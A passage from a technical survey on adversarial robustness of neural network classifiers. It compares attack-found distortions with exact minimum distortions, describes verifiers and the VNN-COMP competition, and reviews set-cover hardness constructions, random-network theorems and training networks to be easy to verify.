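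Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30 or 40 percent closer than the one the attack found. When it was 40 percent closer, the attack's distance was two thirds too large. The worst reported cases are for a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, where the exact search improved on the attack by 21 to 47 percent, depending on the target class. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest example and then settled in a worse local minimum. The attack found the nearest example when it started with a small step toward it, but random initial steps didn't help much.

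The largest comparison is in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023). They used 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, with nine networks for each collection (three architectures, each trained in three ways). The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on every image, including one that only adds random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example of any class. They then computed the exact minimum ℓ∞ distance with the program of Tjeng and colleagues. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

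The pool of attacks overestimated the minimum distortion by 4.1 percent on MNIST and 2.2 percent on CIFAR-10, averaged over the networks. A configuration that needed less computation, about eight hours on a single desktop computer, did about as well, overestimating by 4.7 and 2.0 percent. A straight line fitted to the attack distances accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the exact distances, so on images like these, correcting the attack distance could give a good estimate of r0, though not a certificate.

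Marro and Lombardi propose running an accurate attack on every image that a deployed classifier receives, and flagging the image if the attack finds a differently classified one within distance ε. With an exact attack, this check catches every adversarial example within ε of a genuine image. If x' is such an example for a genuine image x, then x lies within ε of x' and has a different class, so the check flags x'. With an attack that overshoots, x' can get through if its own r0 is only slightly below ε.

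These results suggest that attacks come much closer to the minimum distortion than certificates do, at least in ℓ∞ on small networks. We can't infer from them where r0 lies between 0.86 and 22.2, because that interval is for the ℓ1 norm and a network with 3,072 inputs and at least six hidden layers. The attack's excess over the minimum grew from 4 percent on the 2-layer MNIST network to 19 percent on the 3-layer one, so it could be larger still on this deeper network.

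### Current verifiers and the annual competition

Verification programs have improved greatly since these first measurements. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that eight teams entered the annual competition in 2025, which had 16 regular benchmarks and nine in an extended track. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 13 programs and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 instances on 467 networks. The extended track adds six benchmarks with 245 instances.

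An instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. Some of the benchmarks use networks far larger than any with exact distortions. (The time limits here are averages, calculated from each benchmark's total.)

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 min |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
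| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 min |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 1 hour |

A network can be in the competition even if no program can verify it, and the official scores don't show what share of the instances stayed undecided. A program gets 10 points for each correct answer, nothing for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers then express its total as a percentage of the best program's total on the same benchmark, so the best program scores 100 even if it solved only a tenth of the instances.

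The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, starts from linear bounds on each ReLU, as Fast-Lin does, but adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the final result. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases, for example by fixing a neuron as on or off, and computes new bounds for each case on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it can switch to a mixed-integer program like that of Tjeng and colleagues. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines similar techniques. Its developers wrote it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

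Part of the competition is now easy. One of the organizers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately simple program that runs one attack and then computes bounds without splitting into cases. It came ninth of 13. It is partly meant to expose benchmarks that require almost nothing more.

Some "safe" answers in the competition are not proofs. The rules accept a "safe" answer unless another program produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, infers some of its "safe" answers from sampled inputs, and its developer says they are unsound. NNV, which finished fifth, has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

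Deng and colleagues report the share of instances left undecided when only a few pixels change. Their ℓ0 verifier, FocusBranch, verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidate instances (87.8 percent) with a time limit of 30 minutes, or an hour for the largest network. It failed to verify only 0.2 percent of instances with three changed pixels and 1.2 percent with four, so most of the failures came with five or six.

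A verifier that determines whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius can also find r0, by binary search. Suppose the lower bound from a certificate and the upper bound from an attack differ by a factor of 26. Each check halves the interval on a logarithmic scale, so nine checks narrow it to within 1 percent. The last few checks are at radii very close to r0, where a loose certificate or an attack that overshoots by a few percent can't settle the result, so the verifier must do so without them. A high success rate at radii chosen in advance therefore doesn't imply the same success rate at computing r0.

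Because of rounding errors, r0 is defined only up to a small numerical error for a network in actual use. In earlier competitions, a counterexample could violate the constraints by a small tolerance, so one program could prove an instance safe while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output violates its constraints by at most 0.0001 still earns its program full points, but no longer counts against a program that answered "safe". Ladner and colleagues note that for inputs extremely close to the boundary, the verdict can still depend on the computer arithmetic.

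### The cases that have no exact value

The exact r0 is known only for cases where a solver finished, so the sample of known distortions overrepresents cases that are easy to solve. Carlini and colleagues report the attack's average distance both for the finished cases and for all 90, which is enough to calculate the average for the unfinished ones and see the direction of the bias.

| Network and norm | Finished | Attack's distance, finished | Attack's distance, unfinished |
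| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.4 | 12.5 |

In all four rows, adversarial examples were farther away in the unfinished cases than in the finished ones, by a factor of up to four. This makes sense, because a larger radius leaves more neurons that could be either on or off, as Tjeng and colleagues confirmed on their networks. The results for FocusBranch fit the same pattern. So averaging r0 over only the finished cases probably makes the network look less robust than it is.

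Distance doesn't fully explain when Reluplex finished, because it finished more often on the adversarially trained network than on the other one, even though the adversarial examples were about four times as far away. Carlini and colleagues checked whether fewer neurons switched on or off between the image and its adversarial example on the adversarially trained network. They found no significant difference and left the question open.

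The effect of selection on the attack's measured excess is harder to determine. For unfinished cases, Carlini and colleagues used the shortest distance the search had found when time ran out. Including these cases lowers the average excess on the ordinary network in ℓ∞ from 11.6 to 6.0 percent, but the lower figure is not a better estimate, because it falls only as a result of interrupted searches having had less chance to improve on the attack.

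Marro and Lombardi left out the cases in which the solver hadn't proved its answer optimal, on average 12 percent for MNIST and 16 percent for CIFAR-10. If the attacks did equally well on those cases, including them would not change the average excess. As an illustration calculated here, if the attacks found distortions twice the minimum on every omitted case, the average excess on MNIST would be about 16 percent instead of 4. The true figure could be higher or lower than 16 percent. A solver that stops early usually still has a lower and an upper bound on r0, and publishing those bounds would narrow the range.

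Which cases are missing depends on the solver as well as the network. To handle ℓ1, Carlini and colleagues wrote each absolute value as a ReLU. This added 784 ReLUs to a network with 72, and on the ordinary network only six cases finished. Tjeng and colleagues used ordinary linear constraints instead, which need no extra on/off variables. On the 500-neuron network, their program still ran out of time on 372 images that an earlier method, based on a different relaxation, had certified. Accepting those certificates reduces the undecided share from 16.45 to 12.73 percent.

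The choice of networks is also selective, and giving the solver more time on the same networks doesn't correct for this. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures and training settings that reasonably balanced accuracy against the solver's ability to finish. With standard training, their networks classified 90 to 96 percent of MNIST images correctly but only 48 to 56 percent of CIFAR-10 images, well below what larger networks achieve. The competition also filters its benchmarks, admitting one to the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it.

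In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn study how robustness varies across a network's inputs instead of reporting one accuracy figure at one radius. They found that the critical radii of most adversarially trained networks don't follow a log-normal curve, so fitting one to the finished cases may not give reliable estimates of the missing values. Exact verification also took so much computation on some of the CIFAR and German traffic sign networks that it limited the precision of the distributions.

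## How the hard networks compare with random and trained ones

The difficulty of approximating a cover network's r0 matters for other networks only to the extent that they share the features that cause it.

The most obvious feature of the hard networks is that their wiring copies the set system, which determines which inputs feed into each element's neuron. Trained networks can also have sparse connections. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) observed in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that adversarial training by itself pushes many weights toward zero. But sparsity alone doesn't make a network resemble a hard set system, and in their experiments sparser networks were much easier to verify.

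Many inputs of a cover network also look equally useful. At the origin, nothing distinguishes a set in the smallest cover from any other set of the same size. In a linear classifier, by contrast, the weights give the inputs a fixed ranking. The pixels of a trained image classifier are easy to rank by their current effect. The comparison depends on how much that ranking changes after a few pixels have moved, which published distances and solving times don't show.

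In a cover network, no small group of inputs can change the class of the starting point. Trained classifiers may share this property in ℓ1. Weng and colleagues measured an average ℓ1 attack distance of 17.2 on their 4-layer MNIST network. Since a pixel can change by at most 1, these attacks changed at least 17 pixels on average, although nearer adversarial examples may exist.

The min-max output also does not change with partial progress toward an adversarial example. If an attacker raises the inputs for all but one set of a smallest cover, the output is still −1, as at the origin. On small trained networks, gradient-based attacks usually find a distortion within a few percent of the ℓ∞ minimum, so the output there evidently changes with partial progress.

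The cover network with one hidden layer penalizes fractional inputs. In an image classifier, such a penalty would make the score dip and recover as a single pixel goes from black to white. Researchers could test for this by varying one pixel at a time, but they can't detect it from r0 alone.

### What a gradient attack finds

The gradient of a network is the list of its output's slopes, one for each input. A gradient attack, such as PGD, takes small steps along it. (The results under this heading are worked out here.)

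In the five-line min-max network for the three-set example, the output is the second-largest input minus 1. At the origin all the inputs tie, so the gradient is undefined. Software usually treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, which gives a gradient of (1, 0, 0) here. The attack below uses steps of 0.1.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | (1, 0, 0) |
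| 1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | −1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | −0.9 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | −0.9 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 20 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 22 | (1.1, 1.1, 0) | 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) |

The first step makes no progress but changes the gradient, and later steps increase the two inputs alternately. The attack succeeds at distance 2.2, and smaller steps bring this distance as close as we like to r0 = 2.

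On larger min-max networks, suppose the attack starts from tiny random inputs, so that no two tie. The gradient is then 1 for a single input and 0 for the rest. The sets with higher inputs cover every element only if that input's set is added. The attack raises the input until it passes the next one up. If the sets with higher inputs now cover every element without the set just passed, the attack leaves that set's input where it is. Otherwise the two inputs rise together. In effect, the attack starts with all the sets, goes through them from the lowest starting input to the highest, and drops each one if the remaining sets still cover every element. It ends with a cover that contains no unnecessary sets, and its distance is the size of that cover.

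Such a cover can be better or worse than the greedy one.

| Instance | r0 | Greedy attack | Gradient attack from a random start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bit strings, 1,023 elements | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two rows, 2,046 elements | 2 | 10 | 2 in five starts out of six, otherwise 10 |
| 100 elements, all pairs and one full set | 1 | 1 | at least 50 in about 95% of starts |

On the bit strings, every cover without unnecessary sets has exactly ten sets, so the attack can't go wrong. In the last instance, one set contains all 100 elements and 4,950 others contain one pair each. The attack drops the full set unless some element has already lost all 99 of its pairs, which is rare. It then needs at least 50 pairs. (A hundred random restarts would almost certainly find the full set here.)

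The same attack fails completely on the published network of Weng and colleagues because the network's first function has a flat stretch. In the three-set example, the attack stops soon after two inputs pass 1/3, where the gradient is zero, but both inputs would have to exceed 2/3 for it to succeed. On the cover network with two hidden layers, the gradient is already zero at the origin.

With one hidden layer, the slope for each input at the origin is the number of elements in its set, minus the penalty rate B. An ℓ1 attack that always moves the input with the steepest slope therefore takes the largest set first, then the set that adds the most new elements, just as the greedy algorithm does. But when B = 1, the attack stalls as soon as no set adds more than one element. In the three-set example, it stalls at (1, 0, 0), where the penalty for raising a second input cancels the gain from covering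 the last element.

All these networks encode the same set-cover problem, and for large instances we can choose their constants so that they have nearly the same r0. But depending on the network, a gradient attack may find the nearest adversarial example, a distant one or none. So an attack's failure doesn't show that r0 is hard to approximate, and we can infer little from its success on one network about another with the same r0.

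### Random set systems

Even set cover is often easy when the instance is random. Take 1,000 elements and 1,000 sets, and put each element in each set with probability 1/2. Any particular five sets cover everything with probability (31/32)^1000. Multiplying this by the number of ways to choose five sets gives about 0.13, so with a probability of at least 87 percent, OPT is 6 or more. Greedy typically needs about six sets, because each one it picks covers a little over half of what is left. (These estimates were calculated here.)

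So the greedy attack is usually optimal or nearly so on the corresponding cover networks. But the fractional certificate is too low by a factor of about 3, because the fractional optimum is only about 2. The small MNIST networks of 2018 showed a similar pattern.

These instances show only that one simple distribution is easy. The hard instances of Dinur and Steurer have a carefully planted structure, and other distributions could be hard on average.

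### Networks with random weights

More is known about networks whose weights are random, as they are before training starts. For these networks, small adversarial changes almost always exist, and gradient steps find them.

A linear function shows why. If its weight vector w points in a random direction, its output at x typically has magnitude about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of inputs and ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. By the formula for linear classifiers, a change of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to flip the sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, that is about 1.8 percent of the image's norm.

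In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that the same distance suffices, up to logarithmic factors, for random ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. They followed the gradient continuously. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed that one gradient step is enough for wide networks with one hidden layer. The step can go in a direction that doesn't depend on the input.

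*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended this to any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. The latest result, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), covers convolutional networks, but only with smooth activation functions. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU.

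| Result | Depth | Width | Distance divided by ‖x‖ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniely and Schacham | fixed | each layer a vanishing fraction of the previous one | 1/√d, up to log factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer | from about d(ln d)² to e^(d^0.24) | constant/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fixed | narrowest layer at least a power of the log of the widest | constant/√d |
| Montanari and Wu | fixed | any, as long as it grows with d | just above the order of 1/√d |
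| Daniely and Mehalel | fixed | channels shrink by a constant factor per layer | constant/√d |

In the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, the constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also show that when the depth grows like a suitable power of d, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

Bartlett and colleagues prove that the gradient barely changes within a ball that is large compared with the distance to the nearest sign change, so the network is almost linear there. Montanari and Wu need this only along the gradient's direction. The min-max network lacks this stability. If it were linear with the gradient it has at the origin, raising one input to 1 would make the output positive, but after an arbitrarily small step the gradient points to a different input.

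These theorems bound r0 from above. The size of the output divided by the Lipschitz constant, the network's steepest slope, bounds it from below. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined this slope up to a constant factor for wide random networks without biases. When the weights are scaled so that the output is typically about as large as ‖x‖, the ℓ2 slope is of order √(d ln(eL)), where L is the number of hidden layers. So r0 is typically at least of order ‖x‖/√(d ln(eL)).

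Together, the two bounds show that, for a fixed depth and suitable widths, a simple formula approximates the ℓ2 distortion of a random network within a constant factor with high probability. The constant depends on the depth and on the failure probability we allow. Dirksen and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves. In the worst case, the cover network with a budget input rules out any approximation factor below about ln n in ℓ2.

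The result is much weaker in ℓ1, the norm of Theorem 3.1. The ℓ1 size of a change is between 1 and √d times its ℓ2 size, so a constant factor in ℓ2 becomes a factor of order √d in ℓ1, or about 55 for 3,072 inputs. The Lipschitz bound doesn't narrow this range, because a random network's steepest slope is of the same order in ℓ1 as in ℓ2. These theorems don't show whether a random network's ℓ1 distortion is easy to approximate.

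Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training destroys the near-linearity. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled the images so that ‖x‖/√d = 1, and for most of 1,000 images gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem that trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer are not robust if there are at most about √d training examples. For MNIST, √d is 28, far below the 60,000 images in the training set.

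Adversarial training seems to make networks less linear. According to Bubeck and colleagues, it can produce networks that are somewhat resistant to single-step attacks but are still vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

### Training networks to be easy to verify

Networks can also be trained to be easy to verify. Xiao and colleagues made weights sparse and encouraged each neuron to stay either on or off throughout the allowed ball. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, their method adds −tanh(1 + l·u) to the training loss. When l and u are large in magnitude, this term is close to −1 if they have the same sign, which makes the neuron stable, and close to 1 if they have opposite signs.

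They measured the effect with the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues. This table covers MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and each row adds a technique to those in the row above.

| Training | Accuracy | Proved robust | Mean solving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| Sparse weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
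| Stability term | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

(The first row is for 100 images with a limit of one hour each, the others for 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes.)

The solving time fell by a factor of about 6,000, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Most of the improvement came from sparse weights. The times exclude the 4 to 10 seconds the program takes to set up each MNIST problem, so the last row's gain in total time is much smaller than 13-fold.

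The tradeoff was worse on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, the stability term raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09 to 20.27 percent, but accuracy dropped from 50.69 to 40.45 percent. The share that withstood the PGD attack also fell, from 31.28 to 26.78 percent. So the term allowed the verifier to finish more often but probably didn't make the network more robust. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than an MNIST one.

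Their method computes l and u for one radius, and its benefit can shrink at other radii. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead take an image and a nearby image chosen to make the values entering each layer's neurons as different as possible, and reward the network for keeping those values similar. They report faster verification at several radii, by up to 450 percent, without a loss of accuracy.

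Certified training goes further by including the certificate in the training objective. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network that Matthew Mirman and colleagues trained this way had 54.2 percent accuracy and 35.2 percent certified accuracy. Both figures were higher than with the stability term, though they were measured on 500 images and at a slightly smaller radius. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) applies the idea to neural controllers and splits the input region into smaller pieces during training.

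The effect is visible in the number of neurons that stay stable across many verification problems. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), networks with standard or PGD training generally had fewer of these neurons than networks with certified training, though the numbers varied considerably between layers and datasets.

Each neuron that becomes stable halves the maximum number of on/off patterns to check. In the five-line cover network, all five ReLUs are unstable in every ball around the origin, because each compares two quantities that are equal at the origin. Training for stability pushes networks away from such ties.

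### Could training produce a hard network?

For on/off inputs, r0 depends only on which inputs the network accepts, not on its weights. Suppose a company trains a classifier to accept an application if, for each requirement, at least one attached document meets it. The requirements are elements and the documents are sets. A network that learned this rule perfectly would have r0 = OPT at the empty application, however its weights turned out. The problem would be hard only for a large and awkward collection of documents, but the rule itself is quite ordinary. (This example is made up.)

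High accuracy would not guarantee that r0 = OPT. If the network wrongly accepted a single application with very few documents, r0 could fall far below OPT, and a test set might contain no such application. One could test this directly by training networks on covers and non-covers from hard instances, then comparing their r0 with OPT.

Worst-case hardness does not determine whether the minimum adversarial distortion of a trained network is easy or hard to approximate. Cryptographic constructions like those studied in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) can yield classifiers whose adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find.

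Training a robust network can also be computationally hard. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes classification tasks for which a robust classifier exists and limited data is enough to identify it, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class (statistical query algorithms) can learn it. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result under a standard cryptographic assumption, for a task whose robust classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs. In such tasks, finding a robust network is hard even if r0 is easy to compute for every network that training produces.
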